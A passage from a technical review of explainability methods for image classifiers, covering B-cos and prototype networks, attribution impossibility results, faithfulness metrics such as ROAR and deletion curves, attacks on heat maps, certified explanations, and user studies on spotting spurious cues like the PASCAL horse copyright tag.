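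Rudin's premise about accuracy is therefore fairly well supported on small and specialised datasets, where the better designs lose zero to four points of accuracy. The evidence is weaker for ImageNet. ProtoPNet lost almost ten points there, and two other prototype networks ran out of memory when Tan and colleagues tried to train them on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. CoDA-Nets trained so slowly that Böhle and colleagues had results for only 100 of the 1,000 classes, on which accuracy was 76.5%.

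### Is an exact sum an explanation?

In CoDA-Nets, B-cos networks and pixel-weight networks, the logit equals a sum of pixel values times weights. As with other complete attributions, many different sets of pixel contributions could add up to the same logit.

In the two-cue example at (1, 2), the weights only have to satisfy w_a + 2w_b = 1.

| Requirement | Weights | Shares of a and b |
|---|---|---|
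| Use only a | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 |
| Smallest total weight | (0, 0.5) | 0 and 1 |
| Equal weights | (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Weights aligned with the input | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 and 0.8 |

The penalty in the pixel-weight network favours the second row, and the alignment in CoDA-Nets favours the last. Each design influences how credit is assigned, much as the choice of baseline or path does in a post-hoc method.

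The weights also depend on the whole image, through many layers of computation that the sum leaves out. Kadra and colleagues justify their attribution w_i x_i as the drop in the score when input i is set to zero, but they hold the weights fixed. In the real network, changing the input would change the weights too.

A single B-cos unit shows the problem. For x = (3, 4), ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, the output is 1.8, and the pixel map assigns 1.8 to the first input and 0 to the second. But setting the second input to zero raises the output to 3. The second input was lowering the output by worsening the alignment between x and ŵ, which the map does not show. Gradient times input, which accounts for the changing weights, gives 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8.

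Wolf and colleagues prove that B-cos maps satisfy the same six axioms as Integrated Gradients, and they call explanations that satisfy these axioms faithful. Their result does not rule out the example, because the sensitivity axiom only covers images that differ from the baseline in a single input, and both inputs in the example differ from the zero baseline.

Defenders of these designs can reply that W(x) is the matrix the network applied to the image, whereas a post-hoc method has to approximate or reinterpret the calculation. Böhle and colleagues also found that removing the pixels with the lowest scores in CoDA-Net maps hardly reduced the network's confidence. This result is a good reason to prefer aligned weights to arbitrary ones. But the map shows only the final weights, and the reason for a label may lie in how the network computed them.

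What people see in a prototype can also differ from what the network computes. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) trained networks on handwritten digits with a decoder that turns each prototype into a picture. In one experiment, the network classified accurately and its pictures looked like the digit 0, but its internal explanation matched the digit 1 better. García-Cuesta and colleagues warn that such mismatches can arise by design or by accident. The experiment shows that this failure is possible, but it used a small network for digits and doesn't establish that the failure is common.

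ProtoPNet displays real image patches, so it avoids decoder errors, but it can still mark the wrong location. A cell in ResNet-50's final grid can depend on almost the whole photograph, so a match marked on a bird's wing may partly reflect the bird's head. Wolf and colleagues cite several studies that found this misalignment in prototype networks with deep convolutional layers.

### How hard it is to explain an additive model

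A truly additive model, in which each input's contribution depends on that input alone, avoids the problem of changing weights:

f(x) = β_0 + β_1 f_1(x_1) + … + β_d f_d(x_d)

People usually regard such models as easy to explain. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) examines how much computation various explanations require in the worst case. In the table, "easy" means that the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, and "hard" means that no efficient method exists under standard assumptions. Each f_i in the additive models here is a small neural network.

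| Question | Additive, few possible values per input | Additive, continuous inputs | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which smallest set of inputs guarantees the label? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| How few inputs must change to flip the label? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| What are the Shapley values of the score? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| What are the Shapley values of the label? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
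| Does a given input ever affect the label? | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The easy cases rely on finding the lowest value that each f_i can take. Suppose three inputs contribute 5, 3 and 1, each contribution could fall to 0, and the label requires a total of at least 4. The first input should be fixed first because it could cause the largest drop. Fixing it guarantees a total of at least 5, so it is a sufficient set by itself. A computer can find the lowest value of each f_i by trying every possible input value if there are only a few. Finding the minimum can be hard for continuous inputs, even when f_i is a small neural network, but it remains easy when f_i is a smooth curve made of simple polynomials.

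Shapley values become hard to compute once the model turns its score into a yes-or-no label, because the threshold makes the inputs interact. This is another reason to explain the logit rather than the label. Bassan and colleagues show that limiting the precision of the model's coefficients can make Shapley values for the label feasible to compute when each input has few possible values.

The easy cases help little with image networks. Pixels usually have only 256 possible values per colour, but a model that is additive in single pixels could not detect an edge, since that requires comparing neighbouring pixels. BagNets are additive in patches, but the 3,267 colour values in a 33×33-pixel patch have too many possible combinations to try, and neighbouring patches share pixels. CoDA-Nets and B-cos networks are not additive in this sense, because every weight can depend on the whole image.

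## Testing whether an explanation matches the network

Networks built to be explainable still need testing, because an exact sum of contributions can leave out the reason for a label. But there is no known correct explanation to compare against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew which pixels mattered to a network, we would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore test heat maps indirectly, by checking for something that should happen if the map is faithful, such as a drop in the score when the pixels that are brightest in the map are removed. Each test relies on its own assumption, so a map may fail because the map is wrong or because the assumption is.

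### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion and insertion scores in earlier comparisons are areas under curves. Each curve plots the network's score against the fraction of pixels removed or restored, with the network rerun after each step. A good map therefore has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

Suppose a photograph has four equal regions, and the score is 1 if the comb or the wattle is visible and 0 otherwise, as in the two-cue example. The table gives the scores after zero to four steps and the area under the straight lines joining them.

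| Order of regions | Deletion | Area | Insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comb, wattle, grass, sky | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Comb, grass, sky, wattle | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Grass, sky, comb, wattle | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |

Moving the wattle to the end of the ranking makes the deletion score much worse but leaves the insertion score unchanged, because the comb alone restores the full score, so both are worth reporting. But both curves use only the ranking, so a map that gives the comb 99% of the credit and the wattle 1% has the same curves as one that splits the credit almost equally.

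Using either curve also means assuming that the score falls because evidence is gone, rather than because the damaged picture looks unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured how badly this assumption can fail. When they removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

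A meaningless map can score well on a deletion test. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) computed gradient maps at the final grid of ResNet-18, where the maps form regular, grid-like patterns. These maps located objects no better than chance, yet deleting the pixels they marked made the network's confidence fall steeply.

### Sensitivity-n

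Sensitivity-n tests the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It removes a random set of n pixels, records the change in the logit and compares that change with the sum of the pixels' attributions. The score is the correlation between the sums and the changes over many such sets. The low correlations that Murphy and Shrestha found on ResNet-50 came from this test, and their best result on a vision transformer was just as low, at 0.081.

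Low sensitivity-n values don't prove that the attributions are bad. Attributions can exactly predict the effect of removing every possible set of pixels only if the score contains no interactions, meaning that removing a set always changes the score by the sum of the pixels' separate effects. In the two-cue example, removing either cue alone changes nothing and removing both lowers the score by 1, so no two attributions can match all three effects. Sensitivity-n thus assumes that the network is roughly additive, and its result depends on both the attribution map and the network. It is still useful for comparing methods on one network.

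### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a way to separate lost information from strange-looking pictures. Their test, ROAR (Remove And Retrain), has three steps.

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test photograph with a trained ResNet-50.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each photograph with the average colour.
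3. Train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered photographs and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.

If accuracy falls sharply, the map highlighted pixels that carried information. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings on ImageNet, Food 101 and the bird photographs of Birdsnap. They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Two control rankings, random order and a Sobel filter, which marks edges, did not use the network.

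The methods included Guided Backprop, which makes a gradient map by discarding negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column comes from a companion test that keeps only the top-ranked pixels, so a higher number is better in that column.

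| Ranking | ImageNet, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | ImageNet, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 63.6 |
| Sobel filter | 65.9 | 44.3 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 67.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 70.4 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of gradients | 11.1 | 12.4 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad of gradients | 10.4 | 9.2 | 53.4 |

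Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than removing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad also failed. On Birdsnap, removing 90% of the pixels in SmoothGrad's order lowered accuracy only from 66.7% to 65.0%. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also ran ROAR with ResNet-50 on Birdsnap and reports that Integrated Gradients performed poorly although it satisfies completeness.

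Part of this failure comes from the ranking. Hooker and colleagues ordered pixels by signed value, so a pixel with a steep negative slope came last, even though a negative slope only means that brightening the pixel lowers the logit. Squaring the values first made the three basic methods slightly better than random, but still far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the results of those two methods, but noticed that both tend to remove whole objects.

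The last column suggests one reason. When the network is given only the top 10% of pixels, Integrated Gradients does better than SmoothGrad-Squared, which does no better than random. Scattered pixels probably provide a sparse sample of the whole photograph, while a solid patch shows one part of it. In the removal test, scattered holes leave neighbouring pixels that contain almost the same information. Hooker and colleagues consider the keeping test less informative because its results lie closer together, but the reversed ranking shows that how scattered a map's top pixels are affects both tests.

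*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports the same conclusion. In its ROAR test on CIFAR-10, accuracy with Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and a Shapley-based method did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method made it perform about as well as Grad-CAM.

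### Does ROAR test the right network?

The retrained network differs from the one that produced the heat maps. Suppose the original network recognises roosters only by the comb, and a map correctly marks the comb. When the comb is removed from the images, a new network can learn to use the wattle, so accuracy stays the same and the correct map looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide important pixels, and they expect accuracy to drop suddenly once all the redundant pixels are gone. That drop would show that the pixels carried information, but not which of them the original network used.

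The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map marks the exact outline of every rooster, removal leaves a rooster-shaped patch of uniform colour, and a new network can learn to recognise the patch. The very low accuracies for SmoothGrad-Squared suggest that such leaks did not keep accuracy high there, but leaks could distort comparisons between methods with closer results.

ROAD (Remove and Debias), a successor to ROAR, addresses both problems. It fills each hole with a weighted average of the surrounding pixels plus a little noise, which makes the outline harder to detect. It then tests the network being explained, without retraining, so it needs far less computation than ROAR. But a photograph with large filled-in areas is still unusual, so ROAD relies on a weaker form of the assumption behind deletion curves. Mehrotra and colleagues used this kind of replacement to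 evaluate H-Sets.

### Synthetic data with known parts

Researchers can decide in advance which features matter if they use artificial data. Hooker and colleagues generated examples with 16 features, of which only four depended on the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the removed features had been informative. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) were gone and they began removing the informative ones. They take this as evidence that retraining is necessary.

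Another reading is possible, because all 16 features also contained the same random disturbance. A smaller example shows why this matters. Let the label depend on z, and let the two features be

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Here η is random and unrelated to the label. The second feature alone contains no information about z, but x₁ − x₂ equals z exactly. A good linear model therefore gives the features weights of 1 and −1, and removing x₂ damages it. The linear model with 16 features could use its 12 uninformative features in the same way, which probably explains much of the early fall in accuracy. After retraining, the four informative features were enough to cancel the disturbance.

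With synthetic data, we therefore know which part of each image determines the label, but the network may not rely on that part. A safer design also changes that part and checks that the network responds, as Lei You did in the experiments with swapped backgrounds.

### Composite images

The grid pointing game builds test images from real photographs. One arranges several photographs of different classes in a grid, explains the logit of one class and computes

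score = positive attribution inside the right photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid

A uniform map scores 0.25 on a 2 by 2 grid, and a perfect map scores 1. The test assumes that all the evidence for a class lies in its own photograph. If a grid contains a rooster and a hen, the hen may well raise the "rooster" logit, and a map that correctly showed this would lose points. The network was also not trained on grids. Anani and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by using only photographs that two networks had classified with high confidence.

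A good location score does not show that a map depends on the network at all, because an edge detector can outline the main object in most photographs without using the network.

### Randomizing the weights

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple check for this problem. It replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compares the new heat maps with the original. A map that hardly changes cannot be explaining what the network learned. A related check keeps the trained weights and compares the maps for two different classes.

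Kavak and Wachinger compared the maps for different classes using a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical maps. Guided Backprop scored 0.980 on ResNet-50, so its maps were almost the same whichever class was being explained. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM, scored 0.860. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.612 across ResNet-50 and a transformer. Yet the brightest pixel was on the object in 83.7% of photographs for Guided Backprop and 90.9% for Guided Grad-CAM, the highest of all 15 methods.

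Some backward rules lose information about the class because they average relevance at each layer. Under the z-plus rule, every share of relevance is zero or positive, so no negative shares preserve the difference between classes. Suppose one unit passes 2/3 of its relevance to the first input and 1/3 to the second, another unit does the opposite, and three layers in a row work like this. Starting with all the relevance on the first unit gives a final split of 14/27 to 13/27, and starting with it all on the second gives 13/27 to 14/27, so the two maps are nearly identical.

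A randomization test can expose a bad explanation method, but passing it does not show that a method is good. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) included maps of random noise among its test cases. These did well when the weights changed, because a new random map never resembles the old one. Conversely, a faithful map may stay partly the same, for instance because both the trained and the random network respond to strong edges.

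### The metrics disagree too

Different methods often give different explanations for the same prediction, according to the survey by Sarpong and Commey. Tests of these methods do not resolve the disagreement, because different tests rank different methods as best.

Stassin and colleagues applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods. They tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 on ImageNet, with 2,000 images from each dataset. They also included three dummy maps: random noise, a Sobel filter and a blob that is always in the centre. Six of the metrics measure faithfulness. No two of these six agreed significantly in all three settings when removed pixels were set to black.

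The replacement colour also changed the results. Stassin and colleagues compared rankings of methods using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. For pixel flipping, another name for the deletion test, some pairs of replacement colours gave a τ below 0.2. Only Selectivity, which removes patches instead of single pixels, had a τ above 0.85 for every pair of colours. With white replacements, the τ between pixel flipping and one of the other metrics was −0.67, so they ranked about five out of six pairs of methods in opposite orders.

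Every faithfulness metric should have ranked the dummy maps last, but none did so in all settings. Pixel flipping and Selectivity ranked random noise highly on ResNet-50, and one metric ranked the central blob first on one dataset and last on another. As in the tests of SplitCAM, scattered holes in an image may disrupt a network more than the loss of one solid region.

Kavak and Wachinger's method, which averages over 16 noise baselines, ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine metrics, including tests of faithfulness, location and class sensitivity. A method that ranks first on such different tests is a better choice than one that ranks first on a single test, even if no test is reliable alone. However, all their faithfulness tests replaced pixels with the same average colour, so a different replacement could change the ranking.

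Much of this evidence concerns ResNet-50, which Hooker, Stassin, Murphy, Kavak and their co-authors all tested. None of them tested WideResNet-28-10. The closest substitute is the ResNet-50 that Stassin and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. Its rankings differed from those on ImageNet, so results for ResNet-50 may not carry over to WideResNet-28-10.

### What complete attributions cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on using attributions to predict how a model responds when one feature changes. Better metrics cannot remove this limit, which applies to questions such as whether brightening a pixel would raise the score, or whether the score depends on that pixel at all.

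The theorem covers methods that are complete relative to the average score over the baseline, which may be one image or many. The methods must also be linear in a limited sense: if the score is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions.

There are also two assumptions about the setting.

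- The feature can vary within an interval around its present value, and the baseline has some chance of lying outside that interval. A black pixel with a black baseline would not qualify.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Two models of a single feature t show how the proof works. The feature's value is 1 and its baseline is 0.

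A(t) = t + 6·max(0, 0.5 − t)

B(t) = 2 − t + 2·max(0, 0.5 − t)

Both models score 3 at the baseline and 1 at t = 1. There is only one feature, so by completeness its attribution is 1 − 3 = −2 in both models. But near t = 1, model A's score increases with t and model B's decreases, so the attribution alone is not enough to tell which model produced it.

The general proof follows the same plan. Linearity reduces the problem to one feature, and completeness then implies that this feature's attribution equals the score minus the average score over the baseline. Changing the model far from the image can give this average any value without affecting the model's behaviour near the image, so any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour.

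Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of hypothesis tests. Take any rule that turns attributions into a yes-or-no answer about the model. Its sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the chance of answering "no" when it is absent, both for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip that ignores the attributions achieves exactly 1, so the theorem rules out any guarantee of doing better than guessing. Sarpong and Commey inaccurately summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Integrated Gradients satisfies both requirements, and the theorem shows that satisfying them is not enough to answer questions about local changes.

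Training may rarely produce such models, in which case attributions could work well on average. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on ten small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, each about 80% accurate. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the change in the network's output. Integrated Gradients and Shapley estimates predicted it about as well as guessing, but so did gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. Single pixels affect the output so little that this is a very hard test, and the results are weaker evidence about attributions for whole regions.

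The theorem leaves several options open. All the common methods recover a linear model correctly. The gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, one can query the model directly. If the score changes by at most L per unit of the feature, the feature varies over a range set by δ, and an effect of size ε would matter, then n random queries detect the effect with a probability of at least

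1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 queries are enough for a 90% chance. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate about 20,000 queries for an example with a 5% change in the values of ten pixels together. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so researchers can use this approach to answer a precise question about a watermark, but not to replace a heat map of the whole photograph.

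*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, that ordinary attributions cannot represent certain very simple functions of a single group of correlated features. It proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead. The counterexamples of Bilodeau and colleagues are also simple, as models A and B show, although *Sum-of-Parts* presents its own result as more surprising because its functions are simple.

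*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof about equally good models that rely on different correlated features. If one model relies more on feature 1 and another more on feature 2, a ranking that is faithful to each must change between them, unless it leaves the two features unranked. This matters to someone who retrains ResNet-50 and expects the same explanation, but it does not rule out a faithful ranking for one fixed network.

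### Changing the heat map but not the label

Heat maps can also change while the photograph and its label appear to stay the same. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) made faint alterations to ImageNet photographs and explained the labels predicted by a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and a Shapley-based method all changed much more than under random noise of the same strength, while the predicted probability changed little. The attack used only the network's predictions and explanations, whereas earlier attacks, beginning with Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), usually required access to the weights. Some of the stronger alterations were visible, so not all of the results come from imperceptible changes.

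Geometry explains why this is possible. The images that share one logit value form a surface in the space of all images. ResNet-50 has 150,528 input values, so 150,527 independent directions run along the surface and only one leaves it. The gradient is at right angles to the surface. Moving along a flat surface does not turn the gradient, but moving along a curved one does. On a circle of radius r, a step of length s turns the gradient by s/r radians. With a radius of 0.1, a step of 0.1 turns it by 57 degrees without changing the logit.

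In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at angles, and many small pieces together act like a tight curve. An ordinary adversarial perturbation crosses the surface to change the label, while an attack on an explanation moves along it. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input combines the gradients of many pieces, so the averaged gradient changes direction more slowly.

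A changed gradient map may correctly describe the altered image, because the gradients there are different. In that case, the reader is wrong to assume that the same picture and label must have the same explanation. Other manipulations change the map even though the decision process stays the same in every relevant way. Suppose a model multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2, which gives 6. If we add 1 to every input and subtract 2 from the output to compensate, the output is still 2 × 4 − 2 = 6, but gradient times input rises from 6 to 8. Pesce and colleagues cite earlier work that used such a shift. Integrated Gradients is unaffected by the shift only if its baseline shifts too.

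### What certified explanations guarantee

Defences such as smoother training make these attacks harder but do not rule them out. Anani and colleagues offer a guarantee for individual pixels that works with any heat-map method.

1. Add random noise with a standard deviation σ to the photograph and compute its heat map. Repeat this 100 times.
2. In each map, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
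3. Certify a pixel if it gets the same mark with a probability above a threshold τ, and otherwise leave it undecided.

The statistical test in the last step has a confidence of 99.9%. A certified pixel keeps its mark for every change to the photograph whose length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10.

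This radius is small. If colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a one-step change to every value in a 224 by 224 photograph would be invisible, yet its length would be about 1.5, fifteen times the radius. The guarantee also applies to the combined map from many noisy copies, not to the original heat map.

Anani and colleagues certified 12 explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks. The networks included ResNet-18, ResNet-152 and Wide ResNet-50-2, but not ResNet-50 or WideResNet-28-10. RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP, while gradients and Integrated Gradients had almost none. RISE and LRP also had the best overall balance of stability, location and deletion results.

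A stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the network. At the final grid of ResNet-18, gradients and Guided Backprop were among the most stable methods because they produced nearly the same grid-like pattern every time, yet their maps located objects no better than chance. The central blob of Stassin and colleagues would be even more stable, with every pixel certified, because it never changes.

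## Whether explanations help people find a classifier's mistakes

An explanation can match a network's computation and still be useless to its reader. People use explanations for at least three purposes: to predict how the network will label new photographs, to decide whether to accept a particular answer, and to discover that the network relies on a wrong cue.

An explanation may help people predict a classifier's answers without helping them find its mistakes. For example, a map that shows a classifier responding to a dog's head may help someone predict the classifier's next answer, but it doesn't show whether the classifier named the right breed.

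### The horse classifier that read a copyright tag

The best-documented discovery of a wrong cue concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used it to compare a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edge patterns in small patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

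LRP maps placed the deep network's relevance on the horse and the Fisher vector classifier's mostly in the bottom left corner, where the photograph had a small copyright tag. To check whether this was systematic, Bach and colleagues averaged the maps over random samples of 47 to 177 images for each class and classifier. The corner stood out in the average too. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in years of using the benchmark.

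Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed the finding by editing photographs. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag from the photograph, and it classified a sports car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the picture. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

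They also grouped the maps automatically, so that nobody had to look through them one by one:

1. Compute an LRP map for every test photograph of a class and shrink it to 20 by 20 values.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
3. Let W be the table with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and D the table with each map's number of links on the diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of D − W equals the number of groups with no links between them.

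For example, four maps that form two linked pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean there are two groups. Groups of real maps usually overlap a little, so Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of D − W and looked for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. In the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, they identified four strategies: finding a horse and rider, a tag in upright photographs, a tag in wide photographs, and the hurdles of a show-jumping course.

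The grouping also exposed a flaw in the deep network. To make photographs square, the researchers had padded them by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue strip, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. People had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing the flaw.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that a single test image can expose a flaw like the copyright tag. That may be true of a small tag in a corner, far from the horse, especially when a second classifier's map is available for comparison. Other cues, such as the padding, can be easier to overlook, and finding one wrong cue doesn't show how many others people missed.

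The classifier that depended on the tag was not a deep network, but deep networks can make the same mistake. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a deep network trained to separate these horses from ImageNet photographs also gave high scores to the tags.

### Planting a wrong cue

Researchers can run a more controlled test by planting a cue themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, then trained ResNet-50 and a small network on the altered datasets.

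They then checked whether each network had learned the cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They considered a network flawed if more than 85% switched and sound if fewer than 10% did.

The table gives the structural similarity between heat maps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues regard values above 0.75 as high and values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak.

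| Images | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Ignores tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Ignores tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

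The maps mark the tag when the network relies on it, but often also when the network ignores it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better when the network ignored the tag. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network relies on it, but it is a reason to edit the image and test the network, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

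Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On such images, the similarity between the flawed network's maps and the sound network's maps was 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backprop. The maps therefore differed considerably, but this is of little practical help because a person inspecting a network rarely has a sound copy to compare it with, and two sound networks might differ as much.

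*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) more hopefully suggests that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all kinds of explanation on this task. A person still has to notice the cue, even if an explanation contains enough information to reveal it.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers told only some participants about possible wrong cues. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study included TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user has chosen, and a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives median ratings.

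| Explanation | Sound network, not warned | Sound network, warned | Flawed network, not warned | Flawed network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked for people without a warning, because none led them to reject the flawed network. This slightly understates how much the heat maps helped. With SmoothGrad, the flawed network's median rating was one point below the sound network's, while people without explanations rated both at 4. But a rating of 3 is neutral and would not stop a hospital from using a flawed network. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV clearly rejected it, and TCAV requires someone to think of the tag and collect examples of it first.

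### Predicting what the network will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could learn a classifier's rules well enough to predict its answers. Participants first saw photographs with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted its labels for new photographs without heat maps, so the maps couldn't give away the answers, and participants got no credit for merely liking an explanation.

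The study had 1,150 participants and three tasks, each with two possible answers. In the first, a classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. The second used leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had mislabelled. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over three sessions. One control group saw maps that marked generally eye-catching areas and contained no information about the classifier.

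| Maps during learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Eye-catching areas | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |
| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 80 | 57 |

The husky result is the best experimental evidence that people can learn about a wrong cue from heat maps. It is compatible with the study of planted tags because the husky cue filled the background of the photographs and participants saw many examples. On ImageNet, no map noticeably improved performance, and most groups shown maps did slightly worse than people who saw none.

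### Deciding when to trust an answer

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four classes and chose the correct class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanations. The table gives the results for bird species, in percent. ProtoTree is a network that compares a photograph with a series of prototypes arranged in a decision tree.

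| Explanation | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed | Chose correct class, network right | Chose correct class, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | – |

People believed most of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but they had no group without explanations, so we cannot tell how much of the trust came from the explanations. The last column is also hard to interpret, because when a network is wrong, a faithful map should show strong evidence for the wrong class and could well lead people to choose it.

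The result for BagNet is more worrying. Its maps add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant. Kim and colleagues asked people which of four classes the network had chosen. People only had to find the map with the most evidence, but they were right 50.4% of the time when the network was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong. An exact decomposition is of little use for finding mistakes if people cannot see which total is largest.

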